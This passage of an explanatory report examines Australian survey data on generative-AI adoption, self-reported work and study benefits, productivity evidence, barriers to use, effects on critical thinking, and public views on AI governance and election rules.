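| March 2023 | 9% | YouGov, had used ChatGPT | 23% |
| Oct–Nov 2023 | 16% | Google and Ipsos, past year | 38% |
| Jan–April 2024 | 22% | Notley and Chambers, text-based services | 39% |
| Sept–Oct 2024 | 33% | Google and Ipsos, past year | 49% |

The curve is between 14 and 22 points too low each time, even though "ever used" is the broadest of these measures.

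Faulty memory explains part of the gap. People tend to remember events as more recent than they were, an error that survey researchers call telescoping. Someone who first tried ChatGPT in early 2023 may recall it as "1 year ago" in late 2025. Such errors make growth look steeper than it was. The rebuilt curve rises by 17 points between October 2023 and October 2024, while Google and Ipsos measured a rise of 11 over the same year. But their measure leaves out people who had stopped using AI, which would slow its growth.

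The answer options were also coarse. In the table, "2 years ago" means at least two years but less than three. If respondents rounded to the nearest year instead, some of those who answered "2 years ago" had started only 18 months earlier, and the curve should be even lower in 2023 and early 2024. The 4% in the first row may be a sign of rounding, because ChatGPT was not yet available in October 2022. Those respondents must either have used earlier tools, such as image generators, or have got the date slightly wrong.

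But wrong dates cannot explain the whole gap, so some of it must come from differences in who answered the surveys and what they counted as use. For the ANU survey to match the 49% that Google and Ipsos found in 2024, practically every user in it would have to have started by October of that year, including the 32% who gave a later date.

One possible explanation is that some people forgot they had used generative AI. In Notley and Chambers' survey in early 2024, two-thirds of those with any experience of the services had only tried them. Someone who typed a few questions into ChatGPT and never went back could easily answer "no" 18 months later, and would then be missing from both the curve and the 48.6%.

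The samples also differed. An online panel that attracted keen users of technology could have inflated any one of the earlier results, but this does not explain the 45.6% from the Digital Inclusion Index, whose sample included people who were offline. The curve had reached only about 43% by May 2025, the latest date given for the end of the Index's interviews.

Ipsos iris does not rely on memory, because it meters what people do on their phones, computers and tablets. In April 2025 it counted 12.7 million people on AI websites and apps, or 57% of Australians aged 14 and over, while the rebuilt curve stood at 42%. Among people aged 65 and over, it counted 40%, more than twice the share of that age group in the ANU survey who had ever used generative AI. The meter records any visit, including visits that people would not think of as using AI. The series is also unsteady. It grew by 2.7 million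 people in a single month, and the number of sites and apps it covered rose from 29 to 74 in a year. Even so, it suggests that older people in particular may use more AI than they report.

The rebuilt curve therefore understates use in earlier years, and the 48.6% itself may be a few points too low.

### Expectations for the next year

Most users (59.9%) expected to use generative AI more over the following 12 months, with 42.0% expecting an increase and 17.9% a substantial increase. Another 35.4% expected their use to stay about the same, and 4.7% expected it to fall.

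People who had never used generative AI were much less inclined to use it in future. Of these non-users, 64.5% expected not to use it, 34.1% expected to use it a little and 1.4% a lot. Among those with a positive view of the technology, 75.8% expected to start using it, compared with 26.5% of those with a negative view.

The share of adults who had ever used generative AI would have reached 67% by October 2026 if every non-user who expected to start had done so and nobody else had. The other third had no plans to try it. Such forecasts can be too high, because people put off what they intend to do, or too low, because people also take up tools that an employer or a friend suggests. Roy Morgan (2026) reported that 58% of Australians aged 14 and over were using AI tools in an average four weeks early in 2026, though that figure includes people under 18 and is based on a different question.

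## Whether users' work and study improved

In the ANU survey, just over half of users with jobs and about six in ten student users said generative AI helped them do better. ANU relied on these answers when it announced that "most users" reported an improvement in their job or study. The researchers did not measure anyone's work or marks. Studies elsewhere that did measure these have found results ranging from large gains to losses.

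### How many users reported a benefit

Herrington and colleagues asked users with jobs whether they agreed that generative AI "improves how well you do your job", and asked students whether it helped them as students.

| Answer | Improves how well I do my job | Helps me as a student |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 11.9% | 16.4% |
| Agree | 39.9% | 43.4% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 28.2% | 24.1% |
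| Disagree | 11.9% | 10.2% |
| Strongly disagree | 8.1% | 5.8% |

Before rounding, the top two rows add up to 51.9% of workers and 59.9% of students. The margin of error for workers is more than two points, so the true share could be slightly under half. The student majority is larger but is almost certainly based on fewer people.

Many of the workers used generative AI in their jobs less than once a week, so they had little chance to notice a benefit. Agreement was probably higher among regular users, but Herrington and colleagues do not report it separately.

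The questions also did not measure how large the improvement was. Someone who writes slightly clearer emails and someone who does twice as much work could both choose "agree". The report's executive summary describes the improvements as "meaningful", but the answers show only how many people reported one.

### Time saved

More users reported saving time than doing a better job. Of all users, 72.2% agreed that generative AI saved them time, and 6.4% disagreed.

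Herrington and colleagues then asked those who had saved time what they did with it. The last column below multiplies each answer's percentage by 72.2% to give the share of all users.

| Use of the saved time | Of those who saved time | Of all users |
|---|---|---|
| Personal time | 63.2% | 46% |
| More complex tasks | 59.3% | 43% |
| More of the same task | 58.1% | 42% |
| More creative tasks | 54.6% | 39% |

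People could agree with several answers, and on average they agreed with more than two, so the table does not show how they divided up the time. Someone who spent most of it on extra work and a few minutes on a longer lunch could have agreed with both.

Personal time was the most common answer, but the executive summary mentions only the other three answers. Employers gain from additional or better work, but not directly from their staff's free time. Some of the personal time was unrelated to jobs, because the question included people who used generative AI only at home.

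### Managers and professionals

Managers and professionals were more likely than other workers to use generative AI, and those who used it were more likely to report a benefit. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all workers in each group who had used it and thought that it improved their work:

- Managers and professionals: 0.703 × 0.610 = 0.43
- Other workers: 0.518 × 0.431 = 0.22

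About 43% of all managers and professionals, including those who did not use generative AI, reported a benefit from it, compared with 22% of other workers. Managers and professionals were more likely to use it, and those who did were more likely to report a benefit. These two factors contribute about equally to the difference.

The same calculation for each occupation gives less certain results, because some of the groups were small.

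| Occupation | Had used generative AI | Users who said it improved their work | Share of the whole occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 72.5% | 60.2% | 44% |
| Managers | 66.8% | 62.4% | 42% |
| Community and personal service workers | 58.0% | 47.7% | 28% |
| Clerical and administrative workers | 49.3% | 47.9% | 24% |
| Sales workers | 54.0% | 42.5% | 23% |
| Technicians and trades workers | 59.3% | 35.3% | 21% |
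| Labourers | 44.4% | 39.5% | 18% |
| Machine operators and drivers | 47.0% | 32.9% | 15% |

Clerical workers' low use of generative AI is surprising, since much of their work involves text. Use among machine operators looks too high, since it is well above the Digital Inclusion Index's figure. Machine operators who join an online survey panel may be unusually comfortable with computers, which would make the gap between occupations look smaller than it is.

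The survey does not show why managers and professionals benefited more. They may do more of the writing and analysis that chatbots are good at, or have better tools and more freedom to decide how they work.

### Why people misjudge the benefit

To say how much time a tool has saved, people have to guess how long the work would have taken without it. They may also remember a draft that appeared in seconds and forget the half hour they spent correcting it. Many people tend to agree with survey statements whatever the subject, and all the ANU questions on benefits asked whether respondents agreed with a statement.

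People who expect generative AI to help with their work are more likely to try it, so the benefits users report are a poor guide to what other workers would gain.

The Australian Government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Teams, show how hard such answers are to interpret. In the first half of 2024, more than 7,600 public servants in over 60 agencies had access to it, according to GovTech Review's *DTA releases report into whole-of-government trial of GenAI* (2024). The Digital Transformation Agency's *Productivity*, a chapter of the official evaluation, reports that 69% of those who answered surveys both before and after using Copilot said it made them faster, and 61% said it improved the quality of their work. About 65% of managers saw a positive effect on their teams. As in the ANU survey, people were more confident about speed than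 quality.

The participants also estimated how many hours a day Copilot saved them on particular activities, including 1.1 hours on summarising and 1.0 on first drafts. The average savings for the seven activities in one table add up to 5.4 hours a day, most of a working day. Few people do all seven every day, and the Digital Transformation Agency describes the estimates as a likely upper bound. It also found that drafts almost always needed editing and that some staff read whole documents to check for errors. For each activity, 3% to 7% said Copilot had added time.

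Treasury ran its own 14-week Copilot trial with 218 staff from May to August 2024. The Australian Centre for Evaluation's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) reported weaker results. Most participants used Copilot two or three times a week or less. Before the trial, 6% expected it to be of little or no use for their work, and afterwards 59% found it was, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn’t treasured by Australian government*. Participants found it helpful for basic tasks such as finding information and writing minutes. The evaluators found no clear evidence that it improved the results of Treasury's work, and many staff and managers were neutral on the question.

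The evaluators calculated that a Copilot licence for a mid-level employee would pay for itself if it freed 13 minutes a week for more valuable work. So a tool can be worth buying even if its effect on total output is too small to notice. But Treasury did not measure time saved or compare Copilot users with similar staff who didn't have it.

### Experiments at work

A randomised experiment provides that comparison group. Two studies from 2023 did much to establish the view that generative AI raises productivity. Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals with degrees short writing tasks and offered ChatGPT to a random half. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. The study took place in a real workplace but was not randomised. Agents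 with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour on average, and novices 34% more.

Both studies looked at work that suited the technology. The writing tasks needed little background knowledge, and the support agents repeatedly answered similar questions. Early experiments with programmers had the same limitation. Two found speedups of 56% and 21%, but on artificial tasks, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) noted in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

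Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, wanted to test AI on people's ordinary work. They recruited 16 experienced programmers and asked each for a list of real tasks from software projects they already knew well. They used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the programmer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut the time they took by 20%.

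These programmers knew their projects extremely well, had to meet high standards, and used the tools of early 2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. Their slowdown is therefore not evidence that AI slowed down the office workers and students in the ANU survey. The more general finding is that skilled people misjudged AI's effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points and got its direction wrong.

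In August 2025, METR started a follow-up with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part before. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for returning programmers and by 4% for new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. The first runs from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase, and the second from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

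The true speedup was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from US$150 to US$50 an hour, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record their time.

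METR then surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) explains that people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. They finish these tasks far sooner than they could have alone, but the tasks add little value. The ANU question about saving time is closer to METR's measure of speed, and the ANU question about doing a job well is closer to its measure of value.

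Even the lower estimates may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. METR could examine published work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. The sample was also far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

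METR has also tried to estimate time savings without asking users. It collected 5,305 records of sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. These estimates implied that the staff completed the tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code. METR (2026) treats this as a loose upper limit and believes the real gain in productivity was much lower.

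Together, these studies suggest that AI was speeding up programmers by 2026, though by an unknown amount. They provide little evidence of how much AI helped people search for facts and write emails, which were more common uses than programming in the ANU survey.

### Pay, hours and output

Experiments measure single tasks. If the savings were large across whole jobs, they might also change people's earnings, working hours or output.

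In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked Danish workers' survey answers about AI to official records of their pay and hours. The survey, from late 2024, covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, teaching and programming. They compared how pay and hours had changed since ChatGPT's launch for workers who used chatbots and for similar workers who did not.

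The effects were close to zero, and the results ruled out an average change of more than 2% in either direction. The same was true of daily chatbot users and people who reported large productivity gains. An earlier version of the study by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put average time savings at 3%, or a little over an hour in a 38-hour week.

The Danish records make it unlikely that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 produced large productivity gains that workers shared. Productivity may still have risen while pay stayed the same, since an employer can keep the gain. The records also end in December 2024, before the newer programming agents became common.

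In the study, 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks. Some had new tasks, such as checking AI output. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to raise average earnings.

A South Korean survey came closer to the ANU finding about personal time. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. It asked about each main task separately, which should be more accurate than asking for a general impression, though the answers were still self-reported. People who had used generative AI in the past week said it reduced their working time by an average of 3.8%, though about half of them reported almost no change. Across all workers, including non-users, the average saving was 1.4%.

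Suh and Oh also asked people how much they produced with generative AI, compared with a score of 100 for their output before they used it. If workers had used the time they saved to do more work, those who saved the most time should have increased their output the most. But the correlation between time saved and increased output was 0.008, practically zero. Suh and Oh conclude that people mostly spent the saved time on leisure during working hours, which benefited workers without increasing their employers' output.

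### Students' learning

Students can produce better work without learning more. A student could agree that generative AI "helped" because it explained a difficult idea or because it wrote the essay. In the ANU survey, 53.3% of users had used it for tutoring or educational assistance and 60.0% for writing reports, essays and similar documents, though the figures include workers and jobseekers as well as students.

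*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which people taught themselves a technical subject with either a chatbot or traditional materials. The chatbot group performed better on average, but the gains were very uneven. They depended on how well people could get useful answers from the chatbot, select from them and check them. People who were weak at this gained little or did worse. Marks and prior knowledge of the subject did not predict who would benefit. Giving participants maps of the main concepts narrowed the differences in their results.

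Other trials have tested how well people perform without AI after using it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had programmers learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools, with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users had not worked significantly faster either. But participants who used AI in ways that kept them thinking, such as asking for explanations, learned about as much as those without it. Another 2026 paper, by Liu, Christian and colleagues, reports a similar result in its title: *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

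These trials give some support to a common fear in the ANU survey, that frequent AI use weakens critical thinking. They also show that AI could have helped the 59.9% of student users who felt it did with their assignments without helping them learn more. None of the trials followed Australian students through a course, so the effect on their education is still unknown.

### The dispute over Australia's productivity

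If generative AI were making many Australians much more productive, the gains should eventually appear in national statistics. The usual measure is labour productivity. Danielle Wood, chair of the government's Productivity Commission, defines it as "the value of what's produced per hour worked" in UNSW BusinessThink's *Danielle Wood on what Australia gets wrong about productivity*.

Labour productivity rose by 1% over the year to December 2025, which only returned it to its level of two years earlier, according to Capital Brief's *Productivity back to where it was two years ago*. *Productivity update* (Robson, 2026) reports that it fell by 0.2% over the year to June 2026, as hours worked grew slightly faster than output.

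Several economists see no sign of an AI effect in these figures. The Reserve Bank of Australia wrote in its *Submission to Senate Select Committee on Productivity in Australia* that the measured benefit of AI "is yet to be observed in Australia". The bank has since lowered its forecasts and expects productivity to fall by 0.5% for the rest of 2026, The Nightly reported. The job site Indeed's research arm also saw no sign of an AI effect, according to HRD's *'No clear evidence' that gen AI is lifting productivity*. It found that productivity was still 5.5% below its peak in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

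Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, argues in The New Daily's *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (2026) that the official forecasts are also modest. He points out that Treasury expects productivity to grow by 1.2% a year, with only a fraction of that due to AI. The Productivity Commission estimated that AI would add between $26 billion and $116 billion to the economy in ten years' time. That is about 1% to 4% of today's $2.7 trillion economy, or 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points of growth a year.

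The more optimistic economists generally say the gains are still to come. In CommBank's *AI, investment and regulatory reform key to lifting Australia's flat productivity* (2026), Wood describes AI as a potential source of growth. Humlum and Vestergaard compare generative AI with earlier computers, which businesses used widely before productivity statistics improved, because firms first had to train people and reorganise their work. The business adviser Mark Neely argues in *Australia has stopped at the shallow end of AI* (2026) that Australian organisations approve licences quickly but neglect the training that would change how people work.

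Modest gains could also already exist without being visible in the statistics. Suh and Oh estimated that generative AI saved South Korean workers 1.4% of their time. If Australian workers had saved the same share and used it all to produce more, this would have added less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth over the three years after ChatGPT's launch. Productivity fell by 0.6% in the March quarter of 2026 alone, so ordinary swings could easily hide an effect of that size. If workers instead took the saved time as breaks during paid hours, recorded hours and output would both stay the same, and the statistics would show no gain.

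## What people said limited their use

About two-thirds of Australian adults said that concern about their personal data limited their use of generative AI, and more than half said the same of a lack of training or skills. ANU called both "barriers" in its announcement, but the survey did not test whether people would use generative AI more if these problems went away. Some people lacked the skills to use it, and others did not want to use it.

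### The eleven limits

Herrington and colleagues listed eleven factors and asked respondents how far they agreed that each one "limits your use of Generative AI". They asked only people with jobs about three of the factors and only students about one.

| Limit | Agreed | Strongly agreed (part of "agreed") | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns about use of personal data | 65.8% | 25.2% | 11.6% |
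| Lack of training or skills | 57.0% | 14.0% | 14.4% |
| Critical thinking will decline with frequent use | 53.8% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| Rules at place of study (students only) | 51.2% | 16.4% | 15.7% |
| Writing skills will decline | 48.7% | 14.9% | 22.3% |
| Ability to understand long or complex texts will decline | 48.7% | 15.8% | 21.8% |
| Might signal to future employers that my skills are unnecessary (workers only) | 39.9% | 10.9% | 32.1% |
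| Might signal to my employer that my job is unnecessary (workers only) | 36.6% | 10.1% | 33.3% |
| Workplace rules (workers only) | 35.8% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Less joy in doing tasks | 34.6% | 9.7% | 27.4% |
| Connectivity issues | 32.6% | 7.9% | 28.3% |

Lack of training ranks second by total agreement but only sixth by strong agreement, behind all three fears of losing mental skills.

Women and older people were the most likely to say that data concerns and a lack of training limited their use. People with jobs were less likely to say so. The only significant difference on critical thinking was by gender, with 56.1% of women and 51.4% of men agreeing.

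Herrington and colleagues found no difference by education in how many people said a lack of training limited their use. Yet graduates were nearly three times as likely to have used generative AI as people who had not finished Year 12. A perceived lack of training therefore does not explain this gap. But graduates may expect more of themselves, and so feel untrained at a level of skill that would satisfy someone else.

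### What the question can show

Both users and non-users answered the question. A user might limit their use by avoiding certain tasks or never typing in a client's name, while a non-user might avoid generative AI altogether. Herrington and colleagues do not report the two groups' answers separately, but the totals show that both groups included people worried about personal data. Non-users made up 51.4% of adults. Even if all of them were worried, another 14.4% of adults must have been users with the same concern. That is at least about 30% of users, and the concern did not stop them from trying the technology.

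A third of respondents agreed that connectivity limited their use of generative AI, although all of them were online. Some may have had slow or unreliable connections, but others were probably inclined to agree with any statement in the survey, so some of the agreement probably doesn't reflect real limits on use.

The list also left out several likely reasons, such as seeing no use for generative AI, distrusting its answers or objecting to it on ethical grounds. In a British survey of 3,727 adults, 38% named distrust of AI's outputs as the main barrier, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that privacy and data security came next (32%), followed by ethics (28%) and uncertainty about how to use the tools (25%). If the ANU survey had included distrust, lack of training might have ranked lower.

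### Lack of skills

If non-users mainly lack skills, training should lead many of them to start using generative AI. Melbourne Business School reports that in Gillespie and colleagues' survey of late 2024, only 24% of Australian respondents had any AI-related training or education, and just under half believed they could use AI tools effectively. The Australian Digital Inclusion Index argues that generative AI works best for people who can ask good questions, judge the quality of information and control what they share. Older Australians and people with disability score particularly low on these skills.

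Concern about personal data can also come partly from a lack of skill. In the UK Government's *AI skills for life and work general public survey findings*, 40% felt confident about communicating with AI, but only 15% about keeping their information private while using it. Training could teach people which details to leave out of a prompt, but some concern would remain even among skilled users because they can't control what a company does with the data it receives. In Telsyte's *Four in five AI users now engage monthly*, privacy was the main reason Australians gave for not letting AI act entirely on its own, at 62%.

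But people can start using AI without training. Half of the Australians in Gillespie and colleagues' survey used AI tools at least every few months, and about a quarter had been trained, so at least about half of those users had no training.

People may also gain AI skills by using it. In auDA's *Digital Lives of Australians 2026* (2026), 39% of adults rated their ability to use AI as high, up from 19% a year earlier. People told the researchers they had built their digital skills mostly through everyday use rather than courses. Some non-users who say they lack skills may therefore lack them because they have never had a reason to start using AI.

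### What training has achieved

There is little public evidence of what Australian training schemes have achieved. In its response to a Senate inquiry into AI, the Australian Government (2026) promised to spread AI's benefits partly by "supporting and training Australian workers". Public First, a British research company, argues for training on a website that also promotes Google's courses. It found that slow adopters in Australia were more likely to be older, to have fewer qualifications and to live in rural areas. This helps identify who might need help, but it isn't evidence that a course would change what they do.

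In a British pilot that Google ran with Public First, school staff, trade union members and people in small businesses received between two and a half and five hours of training. Public First's *AI Works* (2025) reports that the share using AI tools at least a few times a week rose from 37% before the training to 71% three months later. Among women over 55, weekly use rose from 17% to 56%, though the sample was small.

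General growth in AI use is unlikely to account for these large increases, because the share of all UK workers who used generative AI at work rose only from 28% to 34% over roughly the same period. But the pilot had no comparison group, and people who agree to attend a course on AI are probably more willing to use it than people who don't. The results also rely on self-reports, and Public First says the pilot was "not a formal academic study".

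Public First's own polls also suggest that skills may not have been the main obstacle. More than 80% of British workers were confident about AI, but most considered it irrelevant to their jobs. In Public First's words, "they just don’t see the point". The training may have worked mainly by showing people what they could do with AI, since the sessions used examples from their own work. If so, some people stop being reluctant once they see a use for AI, and a course on writing prompts might not help them.

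### People who do not want to use it

Among people who did not use generative AI, 75.8% of those with a positive view of it expected to start using it, compared with 26.5% of those with a negative view.

A positive view was not essential, though. Only 18.7% of non-users held one, so those who held one and also expected to start made up:

0.187 × 0.758 = 0.142

Among non-users, 35.5% expected to start using generative AI. About three-fifths of this group were neutral or negative about the technology, and the rest, about 14% of all non-users, were positive. Those who were neutral or negative may have expected to need it for work or study.

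The same figures imply that about 26% of all non-users without a positive view of generative AI expected to start using it, almost the same as the 26.5% reported for those with a negative view. Either the published figure covers both neutral and negative non-users, or neutral non-users were no keener to start than those with a negative view, which would be surprising.

UK research gives more direct evidence that people choose to limit their use. Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 adults on 12–15 June 2026 for *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026). According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% deliberately limited how much AI they used. The most common reason was concern about privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for working the way they already did (22%).

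Generation Z provides the clearest evidence that people don't limit their use of AI simply because they lack skills. Devlin and colleagues found that its members were more likely than older people to use AI regularly and were overwhelmingly confident that they could. They were also more likely to limit their use and to think that AI had more risks than benefits. The 42% includes skilled, regular users who avoid AI for some purposes, so it is not an estimate of how many people reject the technology outright.

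In Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise*, 63% of UK workers also sometimes chose not to use AI tools available to them, and 35% worried about losing critical skills. Henley suggests such worries might explain the choice. In the Australian Government's *AI adoption insights* (2026), about 65% of small Australian businesses not adopting AI said they distrusted its decisions or strongly preferred to keep human control.

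Euronews (2026) reports that a campaign called QuitGPT proposed a boycott of ChatGPT, and that the boycott became much more popular after OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War in February 2026. Training would not address this objection, though people can boycott one company's product without rejecting generative AI as a whole.

Unwillingness and lack of skills often occur together. auDA found that Australians over 50 and those with disability were less likely to use AI, less confident about using it and less interested in learning how it could benefit them. Voluntary courses would probably attract the more interested members of these groups first. To find out how much training raises use among everyone else, researchers would need to offer it to a random selection of non-users and compare everyone who was offered it, including those who declined, with the rest.

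### Whether frequent use weakens critical thinking

Australians worry about AI's effect on children's thinking as well as their own. In the Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report* (2025), many people who wanted to restrict AI use by young people feared that young people would miss out on developing cognitive skills.

The usual explanation is cognitive offloading, in which people hand mental work to a tool and so practise it less. *PAUSE* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Gerlich of 666 people, in which those who used AI tools more tended to do worse on critical thinking. Offloading statistically accounted for the link, which was strongest among younger people. But people who already think less critically may also be more likely to rely on AI.

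Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) adds that workers who were more confident in themselves reported more critical thinking, and that effort shifted from producing work to checking and combining the AI's output. Surveys in this field often measure how people perceive their own behaviour rather than how well they perform, according to *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

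Liu and colleagues provide firmer evidence from three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In two of them, participants worked through fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-5 beside the questions. The researchers had given the assistant the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems.

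| Final three problems | With AI earlier | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: solved | 57% | 74% |
| First experiment: skipped | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment: solved | 71% | 77% |
| Second experiment: skipped | 10% | 7% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. The exclusions, which included a few people who failed an attention check, removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. This left more of the weaker participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone's ability before introducing the assistant, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping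 was not.

In the second experiment, performance seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The 61% of those with access who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so differences in motivation could explain part of this result. The result agrees with *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), which found that guided, reflective use can support critical thinking, while heavy and unguided use tends to weaken it.

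Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version that guided students through the work partly prevented this loss. Another study found lasting losses among undergraduates who had done coursework with AI.

These trials tested people on the kind of work they had just practised with AI, and solving fractions is a narrow test of reasoning. They show that people learned less when they used AI, but not that an adult who often uses it to write emails will become worse at judging an argument.

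Older technologies offer conflicting precedents. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which also declined more steeply over three years. It also cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. The paper calls the long-term effect of generative AI an open question. Answering it would require repeatedly testing the same people's reasoning over several years of ordinary use.

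## What Australians thought about rules, elections and labelling

About two-thirds of Australian adults said in October 2025 that governing generative AI was the government's responsibility. Four in five were concerned about its use in politics, and more than three-quarters wanted professionals' documents labelled if AI had written part of them. At the time, the federal government favoured light regulation, but by December 2026 it was planning mandatory standards and a regulator for companies that develop the most advanced AI.

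### Who should govern generative AI

Herrington and colleagues asked respondents how far they agreed that each of six groups or institutions should be responsible for governing the use of generative AI.

| Who should be responsible | Agreed | Strongly agreed (part of "agreed") | Neither | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 66.2% | 26.2% | 22.9% | 10.9% |
| Individual organisations | 61.0% | 13.9% | 26.8% | 12.2% |
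| Individual users | 59.1% | 14.6% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Technology developers | 49.1% | 13.6% | 27.8% | 23.2% |
| Technology providers | 49.0% | 13.2% | 28.0% | 23.1% |
| An independent authority | 48.1% | 14.5% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

Respondents could agree with several statements. The "agreed" column adds up to 332.5%, so respondents assigned responsibility to more than three of the six options on average. The government's lead is clearest among people who strongly agreed, where its share is nearly twice that of any other option.

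The statements also covered different responsibilities. Organisations and users would govern their own use, while the government would govern use in general. Someone who wanted a national law, a workplace policy and some self-restraint could therefore agree with all three.

An independent authority had the least support, mainly because more than a third of respondents neither supported nor opposed it. Fewer people opposed it than opposed giving the job to developers or providers. The statement began "It should be an independent authority", which respondents may have understood as an alternative to the government, although a government can write the rules and leave an independent regulator to enforce them.

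### Trust in institutions

The survey also covered trust in eight institutions "to develop or manage Generative AI responsibly".

| Institution | Trusted somewhat or completely | Not trusted at all |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 68.4% | 8.6% |
| Australian government | 55.8% | 15.7% |
| International organisations such as the UN | 54.2% | 16.0% |
| European Union | 50.6% | 15.8% |
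| Independent and open-source developers | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| Technology companies | 43.3% | 14.8% |
| American government | 24.8% | 39.1% |
| Chinese government | 17.4% | 48.5% |

Most of this trust was mild. Only 9.2% trusted even universities "completely". There was no neutral answer, so people without a firm opinion had to choose between trust and distrust.

The question also combined developing AI with managing it. A person might trust a technology company to build a good chatbot but not to decide what it should be allowed to do. Universities' high score is hard to interpret for the same reason, since they do not make the chatbots most people use. A university ran the survey, too, and people who distrust universities may have been less willing to take part.

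Comparing the two sets of answers shows that at least 10% of adults thought governing generative AI was the government's responsibility but did not trust the government to develop or manage it responsibly.

Trust in the Australian government varied most by party. The table groups people by their vote in the 2025 federal election, which the Labor Party won.

| Voted for | Trusted the Australian government | Did not trust it at all |
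|---|---|---|
| Labor | 74.2% | 5.3% |
| Greens | 58.3% | 5.9% |
| Liberal | 44.6% | 22.9% |
| Another party or candidate | 35.3% | 33.0% |

The gap of nearly 30 points between Labor and Liberal voters suggests that many people were judging the government then in power. If so, a change of government could reverse the gap even if people's views on AI stayed the same.

Trust was also higher among people under 35 (62.3%, compared with 53.0% of older people), graduates (65.0%) and people in the capital cities (60.0%, compared with 48.5% elsewhere). It was 48.8% among people who had not finished Year 12 or gained another qualification. These patterns remained after Herrington and colleagues took voting into account.

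### Generative AI in politics

In total, 79.4% of adults were concerned about generative AI in politics, with 35.1% very concerned and 44.3% somewhat concerned. Concern rose with age, from 72.8% of people under 35 to 77.3% of those aged 35 to 54 and 86.8% of those aged 55 and over. Women were slightly more likely to be concerned than men (80.7% compared with 78.1%).

Among people who had used generative AI, 74.6% were concerned, compared with 83.9% of those who had not. Users were younger on average, but the difference remained after Herrington and colleagues controlled for age and gender. The survey cannot show whether using generative AI made people less concerned.

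Asked about election campaigns, most respondents agreed that generative AI threatened the democratic process by spreading misinformation (73.6%) and risked leaking sensitive political data (67.2%). Fewer than half (44.5%) agreed that it could help candidates with less money compete on more equal terms, though only 16.2% disagreed.

They then gave their views on how Australia should regulate AI in campaigns.

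| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise false information about candidates online | 78.5% | 5.0% |
| Penalise deepfakes in election campaigns | 78.4% | 5.2% |
| Penalise false information about parties online | 77.9% | 6.1% |
| Regulate the flooding of social media with AI content | 77.7% | 5.5% |
| Penalise false information about policy outcomes online | 77.5% | 6.0% |
| Require campaign messages to name their source | 76.1% | 4.5% |
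| Require parties to report on their use of AI | 75.3% | 5.2% |
| Ban AI in election campaigns | 60.8% | 10.2% |
| AI in election campaigns is well regulated | 22.1% | 43.3% |
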